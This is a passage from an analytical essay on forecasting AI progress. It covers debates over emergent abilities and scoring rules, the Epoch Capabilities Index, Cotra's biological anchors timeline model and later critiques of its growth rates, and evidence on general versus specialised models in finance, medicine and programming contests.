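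Wei and colleagues also found that telling a model to write out its reasoning helped only above a certain size, which was around 100 billion parameters in one comparison. This may be why writing out the steps hurt models on MATH in 2021 but helped Minerva a year later.

The same ability appeared at different sizes in different models. Three-digit addition appeared at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. MMLU scores rose clearly above chance at 280 billion parameters in Gopher and at 70 billion in Chinchilla. Wei and colleagues said that better data could lower the threshold, so their list of thresholds did not show when future models would gain each ability.

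In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Their model resembles the ten-step calculation. If the loss on each token of the answer is ℓ, the probability of getting that token right is e^(−ℓ), and the probability of getting all n tokens right is about e^(−nℓ). When n is large, the share of perfect answers can seem to jump suddenly even if ℓ falls smoothly as models grow. They acknowledged in a footnote that the tokens are not independent, but thought the approximation matched the published jumps well enough.

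They tested the idea by rescoring GPT-3 models' answers, counting how many digits would have to change to correct each one instead of only checking whether it was completely right. The answer to 2,468 + 3,579 is 6,047, so a model that answers 6,147 gets no credit under the usual rule but is only one digit away. Under the new scoring, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size. They also gave the models many more problems and found that even the smallest did better than chance, which the smaller tests had been too coarse to show.

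Schaeffer and colleagues then found that more than 92% of the abilities others had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules, multiple choice and exact match. This is weak evidence if most of the tasks used those two rules anyway. The rescoring experiments are stronger evidence, because they keep the model's answers fixed and change only the score. For LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they applied the Brier score to the model's probabilities for the options.

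Wei and colleagues had already written in 2022 that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they had found that the loss on the correct answer improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They did not think this explained everything, since jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

In a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that people usually care about the score that changes abruptly. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has little use for an answer that is nearly right. He also pointed to a task on which the loss itself changed abruptly, converting text from the phonetic alphabet, and to tasks on which performance got worse over several model sizes before suddenly improving. He wrote that a substitute score that improves smoothly would be very valuable if it let researchers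 predict the abrupt one, but that he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

Other researchers made similar points in the 2024 Quanta Magazine article *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Tianshi Li of Northeastern University said abilities were still unpredictable in one sense, because nobody had explained how to tell which scores would jump or when. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said some jumps remained even with continuous measures. Koyejo maintained that the changes were much more predictable than people believed.

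The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Schaeffer and colleagues made a good case that arithmetic ability improves gradually even when scores jump, and that many other abilities that seem to jump probably do too. Wei's objection matters more for forecasters, because they have to predict the score that people will report. Gradual improvement helps them only if they can measure it in small models, extrapolate it to larger ones and convert the result into that score.

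When a forecaster converts a smooth quantity, such as per-step accuracy, into a score for completing whole tasks, her errors grow. Suppose she expects the next model to get 90% of the steps right in a ten-step task, which would give a score of 35%. If the true figure is 87%, the score will be 25%, and if it is 93%, the score will be 48%. An error of 3 points in per-step accuracy becomes an error of 10 to 13 points in the score.

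### Combining many benchmarks into one index

Another approach is to predict a model's general level instead of its score on one task. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, give each model a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty H and a slope s. The predicted score is then

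score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − H)))

The predicted score follows an S-shaped curve as capability increases. It is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. With a steeper slope, scores go from low to high over a smaller range of capability.

Ho and colleagues fitted the curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but these sets overlap. If one model has scores on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another has scores on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 let the researchers put all three on the same scale. The scale has no natural zero, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the original GPT-4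 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 in its strongest setting scores 2.65. The public index uses the same method with larger numbers.

The method does not assume that capability rises with time or computing power, yet the best models' capability rose in a fairly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On an individual benchmark, the same progress would look flat, then steep, then flat again.

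The formula reproduces known scores quite well. It accounts for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate time horizons, which measure how long a task would take a skilled human if an AI system can complete it at a given success rate. As a check, they held back about 40% of the models, and the index accounted for 85% of the variation, compared with 75% for a single benchmark of hard science questions. But they chose the held-back models at random, so many were probably older than models used in the fit, and filling gaps in existing data is easier than predicting how future models will perform.

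Ho and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real forecast. They extended the straight line from data up to September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The line was slightly too low. All of the models that raised the record after that date were reasoning models, which do more computation before they answer. The researchers had deliberately chosen a date just before these models arrived, which made the test hard, so the small error is encouraging. But it is only one test, and the trend did not predict the arrival of reasoning models, the most important change that year.

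When the researchers let the line bend once, the best fit put the bend in April 2024. Progress was 0.35 units a year before then and 0.69 after, or 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had decided to count as an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method still reported one 38% of the time on average. Separate measurements of time horizons suggest a similar speed-up in 2024, from doubling every seven months to doubling every four, which makes a real acceleration more likely. But the two datasets share many models, so this support is only partly independent. If April is the right date, the acceleration began some months before the first reasoning models, so they can't be the whole cause.

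This kind of index is better for forecasting pace than order, because it gives each model a single number even though models have different strengths. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a test of software engineering and worse on one that involved images. The index implies a rough order, since models should master the easier benchmarks first. However, Ho and colleagues warn that it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all the scores on them are still low. They cite David Owen, who pointed out in 2024 that forecasting is hardest before scores on a benchmark start to rise steeply.

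MATH was in this position in 2021, with a best score of 6.9%. According to the formula, a model at that level needs 2.6/s more units of capability to reach 50%. At 0.55 units a year, that would take almost five years with a slope of 1, or about 19 months with a slope of 3. A forecaster could not have told which slope was right from scores between 3% and 7%, so even with this method they would have had to allow for both.

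### What a reader could have inferred in 2022

The Hypermind forecasters finished before any of the 2022 papers appeared, so they had only the older scaling law, which implied that developers should make models larger and add little training text. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament could have read the papers by Ganguli, Hoffmann, Wei and their colleagues before making their final forecasts.

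A careful reader of those papers had good reasons to expect rapid progress. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that laboratories could get much better results from the computing power they already had. Ganguli and colleagues had argued that predictable losses made large training runs a safer investment, so companies would keep building bigger models. Wei and colleagues had shown that a score near chance on a task was poor evidence that larger models would also fail. They had also listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks that even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models could not yet do, and said new abilities were most likely to appear there. The reader should have assigned a substantial probability to large jumps on hard benchmarks, including those on which every existing model did badly.

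She could not have worked out which of those tasks would come next, or in which year. The formula also left out much of what made Minerva successful. D counts the tokens in the training text but not how many of them are about mathematics, and L does not reflect majority voting. Developers have since come to rely more on improvements like majority voting. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 a growing share of the gains came from work done after a model's initial training and from extra computing power used when it answers, though larger initial training runs still helped.

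## Which inputs did the main 2020 timeline model get wrong?

To get a date from a scaling law, a forecaster also has to estimate how much computing power an ability will take and when someone will be able to afford it. The best-known attempt of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train a transformative AI (TAI), meaning one whose effect on the world would be at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Her central estimate was about 2050.

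### From brains to a date

Cotra measured computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 of them. She first estimated how many it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, but the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she estimated how much computation had gone into producing one. She counted this in different ways and got six estimates, which she called biological anchors.

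The lowest estimate is based on the computation one brain does while a person grows up. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000 because human engineering is usually less efficient than nature. The highest estimate is based on the computation done by every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm, or about 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, that comes to 10^41 FLOP.

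Cotra gave most weight to three anchors in between, which start from the brain's speed and the way neural networks learn. Her formula for them was

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is how much the model computes to process what a person would process in one second. She put it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14. K and α determine how many training examples a model of that size needs. With α at about 0.8, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

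H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. That can be about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for running a company well. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges: up to about 17 minutes, about 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The genome anchor uses the same formula, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

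| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | none given | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's. The medians come from a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, which lists 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one. Cotra had also nearly ruled out compute requirements close to what developers were already using. DeepMind's AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million, and she thought that if a transformative model were nearly that cheap, some company would already have trained one.

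Next she estimated what developers would be able to afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, she expected spending on the largest training runs to rise rapidly until 2025, then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

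The model counts algorithmic progress as extra hardware, so a developer with ten times the physical compute and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. For each year, Cotra estimated how much effective compute a developer could buy. Her probability that TAI was affordable by then was the share of her distribution below that amount. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her own central date earlier, to about 2040.

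### Grading the inputs

Transformative AI has not arrived, so the anchors are untested and nobody can yet say whether 2050 was too late. In his 2026 post-mortem, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, but he is comparing it with what forecasters expect now, and they may be wrong too. The growth rates can be checked against several years of data.

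Alexander relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared a successor to Cotra's model with Epoch AI's measurements. Alexander concludes that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, didn't account for training runs getting longer, and badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI found that their efficiency rose by about 200% a year, which means it tripled.

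Alexander's essay gives 3.6 times a year both as the measured growth in physical compute and as the growth in effective compute that Cotra and her successor had expected. The second use looks like a slip, because Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to about 2.5 times a year.

| Yearly growth | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |
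| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 to 1.4 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 2.4 to 2.6 times | 10.7 times |

By this comparison, Cotra also greatly underestimated physical compute, a harsher verdict than Alexander's. But the columns cover different years. She expected spending to rise quickly before 2025 and more slowly afterwards, so she may have been about right on spending so far. Her slower rate applies to years that have only just begun. The measured figure also includes longer training runs, which she did not model.

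### Why a growth rate can matter more than an anchor

Suppose that developers can afford C FLOP today, that a transformative model needs R, and that effective compute grows g times a year. The wait is then

years = log₁₀(R/C) / log₁₀(g)

Alexander puts the distance at about twelve orders of magnitude, so the top of the fraction is 12. The wait is then about 22 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year, about 12 years at 10.7 times, and about 30 years at 2.5 times. Counting 30 years from 2020 gives 2050, Cotra's central date. The match is partly luck, because growth in her model was not constant, but it is another reason to think she assumed a rate nearer to 2.5 than to 3.6.

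The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much each error lengthened the predicted wait. Raising only her algorithmic rate to the measured 3.0 shortens the wait from about 30 years to 16, and raising only her rate for physical compute to 3.6 shortens it to 18. Algorithmic progress was the bigger error, but if physical compute keeps growing 3.6 times a year, her slower rate for the years after 2025 will have added nearly as much to the wait.

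The next table applies the formula to each anchor, starting from 10^23 FLOP.

| Anchor | Wait at 2.5 times a year | Wait at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 13 years | 5 years |
| Short horizon | 23 years | 9 years |
| Genome | 25 years | 10 years |
| Medium horizon | 29 years | 11 years |
| Long horizon | 35 years | 14 years |
| Evolution | 45 years | 17 years |

Going from the short horizon to the long one multiplies the compute needed by 100,000 but adds only about 13 years at the slower growth rate. Changing the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by about 18 years. The two extreme anchors make a bigger difference, but Cotra gave them a combined weight of only 15%, and they shift the date in opposite directions. Alexander reports that the results barely change if you keep only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days.

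He also thinks the evidence has ruled out the shortest horizons, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and are now working up through tasks that take hours. This confuses the length of the job a finished model can do with Cotra's H, which describes training. A model trained mainly to predict the next word might still manage a job that lasts all day. Several researchers had told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the training compute, which is partly why she gave short horizons as much as 20%.

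### A rate taken from image classifiers

Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six leading image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, stopping each one when it matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Across the six models, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year.

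Cotra had two other comparisons. The running time of commercial software for a standard set of optimisation problems had halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Katja Grace's older survey of six fields suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months, according to Paul Christiano, one of Cotra's advisers.

Cotra then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a fixed benchmark but can't yet work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a transformative model, so any gains would have to carry over from other work. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These arguments were sensible, but they pushed her estimate in the wrong direction. The twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 24 years instead of 30 if she had kept the 16-month figure, and 16 years at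 the measured rate. Her caution accounts for roughly 6 years of the 14-year difference, and the image data for the other 8.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component, and that she expected many readers to change her assumption about it.

Alexander attributes the low rate in the image data to the task being measured, which heavily affects how much progress appears. Later research found that the rate of progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, while training the world's best language model is a hard one.

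The measured 3.0 is uncertain for related reasons. Some improvements help only at certain sizes. The transformer, the design behind GPT-3, beats older designs in large models but does worse in small ones, so an experiment with small models would understate its value. Other improvements, such as careful tuning, may help one family of models but do little for another. The estimate also depends on whether researchers measure how little compute a new model needs to reach an old score or how far better algorithms raise the best score. These can improve at different speeds, and a forecaster who wants to know when a new ability will arrive needs the second measure.

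The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also used image classifiers, asking participants how much more efficient training on ImageNet, a standard image collection, would become by 2024 and 2030. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares their answers with Cotra's inputs and calls it "a bit of a stretch" to extend the ImageNet figure to transformative AI as far as 2100. Of the inputs compared, growth in spending affected the final dates most. After checking the inputs one by one, the comparison's author preferred a doubling time for spending of three years to Cotra's two, which meant slower growth.

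### Davidson's successor model

In 2023, Tom Davidson published the successor that Crox later graded. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* describes how the new model builds on Cotra's three factors: the compute needed with 2020 algorithms, algorithmic progress, and the compute that developers could afford. Davidson's main addition was a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of AI research speeds up that research. According to Alexander, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

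Alexander reports that the model gives 2030 when Crox uses Epoch AI's numbers. The faster growth rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. The recalculation also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32, assuming that 2024 AI systems could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That percentage is a guess and is much harder to check than a growth rate.

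The match between 2030 and what many people in the field now expect is weak support for that date, though Alexander finds it reassuring. The rapid progress of 2023 to 2025 shaped both the new inputs and current opinions, so the two would probably agree even if both were wrong.

### What the critics noticed

Some readers noticed early that parts of the model were underdeveloped. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that Cotra had spent most of her time on the compute requirement, a distribution spanning more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little on the three growth rates.

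The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model came down to an assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. Alexander thinks this criticism was mistaken, since developers seem on course to build powerful AI before Moore's law ends. But Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast of algorithmic progress was based on a single paper about image classifiers. He complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things", and he was right about this input.

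Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for the growth rates instead of distributions. If a forecaster is sure that effective compute will grow 2.5 times a year, then growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years, and she sees no chance of an earlier date. If she thinks that 2, 2.5 and 5 times a year are equally likely, it could take 40, 30 or 17 years, so counting from 2020 she has to give 2037 a one-in-three chance. Cotra's forecast did include early dates, but they came from the spread of her anchors. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected, although he had two more years of data.

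Other criticisms concern the anchors. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, based on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passes on an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about algorithms in 2020. At an improvement of 2.5 times a year, the adjustment amounts to about six years of progress.

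Critics of Alexander's partial defence also object to how Cotra combined her anchors. Averaging helps when several methods measure the same thing with independent errors, but her anchors are rival theories, and a mixture of theories is only as good as the best ones in it. If the computation done by worms, which the evolution anchor counts, has nothing to do with training an AI, then offsetting it with a very low anchor doesn't make the estimate more reliable. This is a fair complaint about the central date but less fair to the report as a whole, because Cotra kept the full spread and gave a 10% probability to every anchor being too low. Alexander says it is hard to tell whether the anchors worked as she intended or she was lucky.

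The most sweeping critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. He expected someone to find a method too different from the old ones to count as a more efficient version of them. He compared this to the aeroplane, which no amount of money could have bought in 1900. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first. He gave few numerical predictions that anyone could check. In *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the debate, Alexander mentions a not entirely serious bet that Yudkowsky had made at even odds on 2030.

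In 2026, Alexander thinks that no such shift has happened, but that Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI before 2050. The second claim is premature because the date is still unknown. The first depends on how one classifies reasoning models. Alexander regards them as a modest change in something Cotra never measured, while his critics reply that they are just the kind of development Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before, so much of its improvement must have come from elsewhere. But extra computation when a model answers soon becomes expensive, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

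## Why did general models overtake many built for one domain?

A forecaster could have predicted every growth rate correctly and still expected the wrong kind of AI, because the same computing power can go into one large model or thousands of small ones. In 2022, many people expected separate systems for fields such as medicine, finance and mathematics.

### The case for specialised systems

The engineer Eric Drexler set out the fullest version of this expectation, Comprehensive AI Services, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He defines an AI service as a system that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a document. General intelligence belongs to the whole collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, so no single system needs to have it.

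Drexler was mainly arguing against the assumption that advanced AI would be a single agent pursuing its own goals, but he also had engineering reasons to expect specialised parts. Engineers usually build complex products from components that they can test and improve separately. Built this way, a self-driving car that talked to its passengers would have separate components for vision, planning and speech. Drexler also doubted that training one undifferentiated network on very different tasks would be worthwhile. Researchers were struggling to get networks to apply what they learned in one video game even to a similar one, so he saw little reason to teach the same system witty conversation and skilful driving.

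The most impressive systems of 2022 seemed to support him. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, learned from about 170,000 known structures and could do nothing else. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote up to a million candidate programs for each problem in a programming contest, and a procedure its engineers had designed by hand picked ten to submit.

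In November 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played Diplomacy. In this board game, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose Cicero's moves. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the plan, and filters removed the bad ones. Over 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average.

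In 2021, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagined that AI would reach expert level at Diplomacy in 2025, using a system built around a giant general model. Meta's Cicero reached that level about three years earlier, with small models combined for this one game. At the time, this looked like evidence that specialisation was the faster route.

After GPT-4's release in March 2023, Maithra Raghu, Eric Schmidt and Matei Zaharia still predicted in *Does one large model rule them all?* that specialised systems would dominate the few most valuable uses of AI. They expected general models to handle the long tail of small, loosely defined jobs, such as sorting a company's customer requests.

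Raghu and colleagues argued mainly that when work is valuable, every improvement in quality is worth making. Suppose a future GPT is useful for driving. A car company would add it to its existing system, find situations it handles badly, and build components for them. After enough rounds of this, the system is specialised again, and the company may have replaced the general model altogether. They also pointed out that firms with valuable private data would rather build their own systems than hand the data to an outside laboratory.

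### What foundation models changed

Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI published GPT-2. A critic who returned to it in 2023 thought it lacked the idea of a foundation model, one large model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Many readers had taken Drexler to mean that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. That is practical when training takes little compute, but very wasteful when a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training to be useful.

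Broad training helps with narrow tasks because many of them rely on the same grammar, arithmetic and everyday facts. A model that learns these from court judgments, chemistry lectures and repair manuals can use them in all three. *Context Matters* (2026), a blog post from Northeastern University, gives an example from accounting. A program trained only on old invoices may assign apples and pears to a certain account but has no basis for assigning grapes there too, while a language model already classes all three as fruit.

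Drexler had partly anticipated this, since he thought a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry. He also noted that a driving system might rarely see a child chase a ball into the road, though children often chase balls in playgrounds. He wanted a separate component that modelled people to supply the missing knowledge. Pretraining, the initial training on broad data, supplies much of that knowledge within a single network.

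Specialised text is also scarce. Bloomberg had gathered one of the largest collections in any field, 363 billion tokens of financial text. By the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 18 billion parameters, a tenth of GPT-3's size. A larger model would need general text as well, which would make it less specialised.

Another reason for building separate systems disappeared once models could follow instructions in plain language. Adapting an older model to a new task usually meant collecting hundreds or thousands of labelled examples and retraining it, whereas a user can now describe the task in a sentence or two.

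The cost argument fits in one line. If n separate models cost S each, the total is nS. If a general model costs F and each adaptation costs a, the total is

F + na

The 2023 critic supposed that automating each task separately would cost $1 trillion, while a general model would cost $999 billion, plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. The first task would cost $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks would cost $10 trillion with separate models and $1.009 trillion with a shared one.

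The figures are invented, but moving from separate models to a shared one affects the order in which abilities arrive. Companies using separate models would automate the cheapest or most profitable tasks first and slowly work through the rest, whereas a shared model may make many tasks affordable to automate at about the same time.

*FinGPT* (2023), a project to adapt openly available models to finance, estimated that training Bloomberg's model cost about $3 million and that adapting an open model cost under $300. The second figure leaves out what another company had already spent on training the open model. Sharing saves money because those who adapt the model don't have to repeat that spending. The comparison doesn't measure the quality of the models.

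A large general model is expensive to run, so a firm that processes millions of similar documents may still prefer a small specialised one. Firms often make these by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large general model's answers, so the specialised model still derives from a general one.

In 2023 Drexler revisited his report and wrote that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models had shown how one technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He admitted that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex, though he didn't think it settled the matter. He still thought his account of services fitted the facts, because companies adapt general models to particular roles. This reasonably defends his picture of the finished products, but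 a forecaster in 2019 would have needed to know what developers would build them from.

### What the bitter lesson did and did not predict

Some forecasters already had an argument that favoured general methods. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a field. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own knowledge into their systems, which helped at first. Then progress slowed, and methods based on large-scale search or learning overtook those systems.

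A general method does not necessarily produce a general model. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 used search, a very general method, but could only play chess. Sutton's argument gave forecasters in 2022 good reason to bet against AlphaCode's hand-designed selection procedure, but less reason to expect that one model would write programs, discuss contracts and answer medical questions. To expect that, they also needed evidence that learning transfers between tasks, and the best evidence available was GPT-3.

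### Finance and medicine

BloombergGPT, which Bloomberg announced the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, is the clearest test of a separate model for one industry. In *BloombergGPT*, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) describe training a 50-billion-parameter model from scratch on roughly equal amounts of financial and general text. They believed earlier models for science and medicine had shown that "general models cannot replace them".

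A few months later, Li, Chan and colleagues (2023) compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* They took BloombergGPT's scores from Bloomberg's paper and included small models that other researchers had trained for each task. The scores below are out of 100. The last row gives accuracy, and the others give F1, which penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

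| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small model for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering chains of questions about accounts | 43 | 76 | 61 |

GPT-4 outscored BloombergGPT in four of five comparisons, two of them by more than 30 points. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names. This is weak evidence that financial training helped, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with only 20 billion parameters, did just as well as BloombergGPT there.

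Financial training still helped when models were otherwise similar. On the second sentiment test, BloombergGPT scored 75, while three general models of its generation scored between 51 and 53, including one with more than three times as many parameters. But GPT-4 was a newer and much more expensive general model, and Bloomberg would have had to retrain its own model to keep up.

The last column of the table shows that the general model isn't always the best. A small model with plenty of labelled examples can still beat it at a narrow task that rarely changes. But the small model can be fragile. The one that scored 83 at finding names was trained on similar financial documents, and the same kind of model scored only 17 when trained on general text.

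Specialisation also returned in a form that needed less computing power. According to *Large Language Model Adaptation for Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2024), FinMA's creators reported that it scored better than GPT-4 on several financial tasks. They fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's openly available general model, by continuing its training on a smaller set of financial examples instead of training a new model from scratch.

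The medical comparison was between two general models, one of which had extra training. Google made Med-PaLM 2 by fine-tuning its PaLM 2 model on medical questions. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested whether GPT-4 could beat Med-PaLM 2 without medical fine-tuning. They tried a plain prompt with five worked examples and a more elaborate method called Medprompt.

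Medprompt first has GPT-4 write out its reasoning on training questions with known answers, and keeps only the reasoning that reaches the correct answer. For each new exam question, it finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning. GPT-4 then answers the new question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt uses the most common answer.

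| Test | Med-PaLM 2 | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, Medprompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam questions) | 86.5% | 81.4% | 90.2% |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 81.8% | 75.2% | 82.0% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 79.1% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 88.7% | 86.4% | 95.8% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 93.8% | 95.2% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4 was behind on seven of the nine tests, tied on one and ahead by a tenth of a point on the other. With Medprompt, it led on eight and tied on one. Its lead on PubMedQA was one question out of 500, but most of its other leads were much larger.

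Nori and colleagues describe Medprompt as a general method, and it improved GPT-4's scores in subjects such as law, accounting and philosophy by about as much as in medicine. In medicine, Medprompt still draws on medical questions with known answers, so GPT-4 had some specialised data. The comparison shows that a few months' work on prompts could make up for the lack of medical fine-tuning, at least in exams, but not how well Med-PaLM 2 would have done with the same prompting. Nori and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams are a poor guide to how a system would perform in a hospital.

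The experiment also weakened one reason for hiring specialists. GPT-4 scored 86.9% on MedQA with reasoning examples it had written itself, and 83.8% with examples clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2.

### Programming contests

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison among OpenAI's own models. It begins with o1, a general reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI gave o1 extra training on programming, added a hand-designed selection procedure, and called the result o1-ioi.

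The procedure split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks and generated 10,000 programs for each part. It ran them on test inputs, grouped the programs that produced the same outputs, scored the groups and chose up to 50 programs to submit. The later model o3 was trained with more reinforcement learning but had no such procedure. The table gives the models' ratings on problems from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests.

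| System | Rating | Percentile among human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, and three-quarters of that gain came from the selection procedure. Then o3 beat the specialised system, o1-ioi, by another 510 points. On the IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points with the 50 submissions that the rules allow, well below the gold-medal mark of about 360. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems, and it scored 396.

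During training, o3 developed a partial substitute for the hand-designed procedure, often writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one. This is close to what Sutton's argument would predict, although the test can't separate the benefit of a general approach from the benefit of more training. OpenAI also chose and ran all the comparisons.

Hand-designed selection remained useful for weaker models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. Their scaffold, the software around the model, used it to generate many programs, grouped the programs by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. The scaffold was built for the contest, so the result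 supports both general models and domain-specific design.

### The Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and 2025

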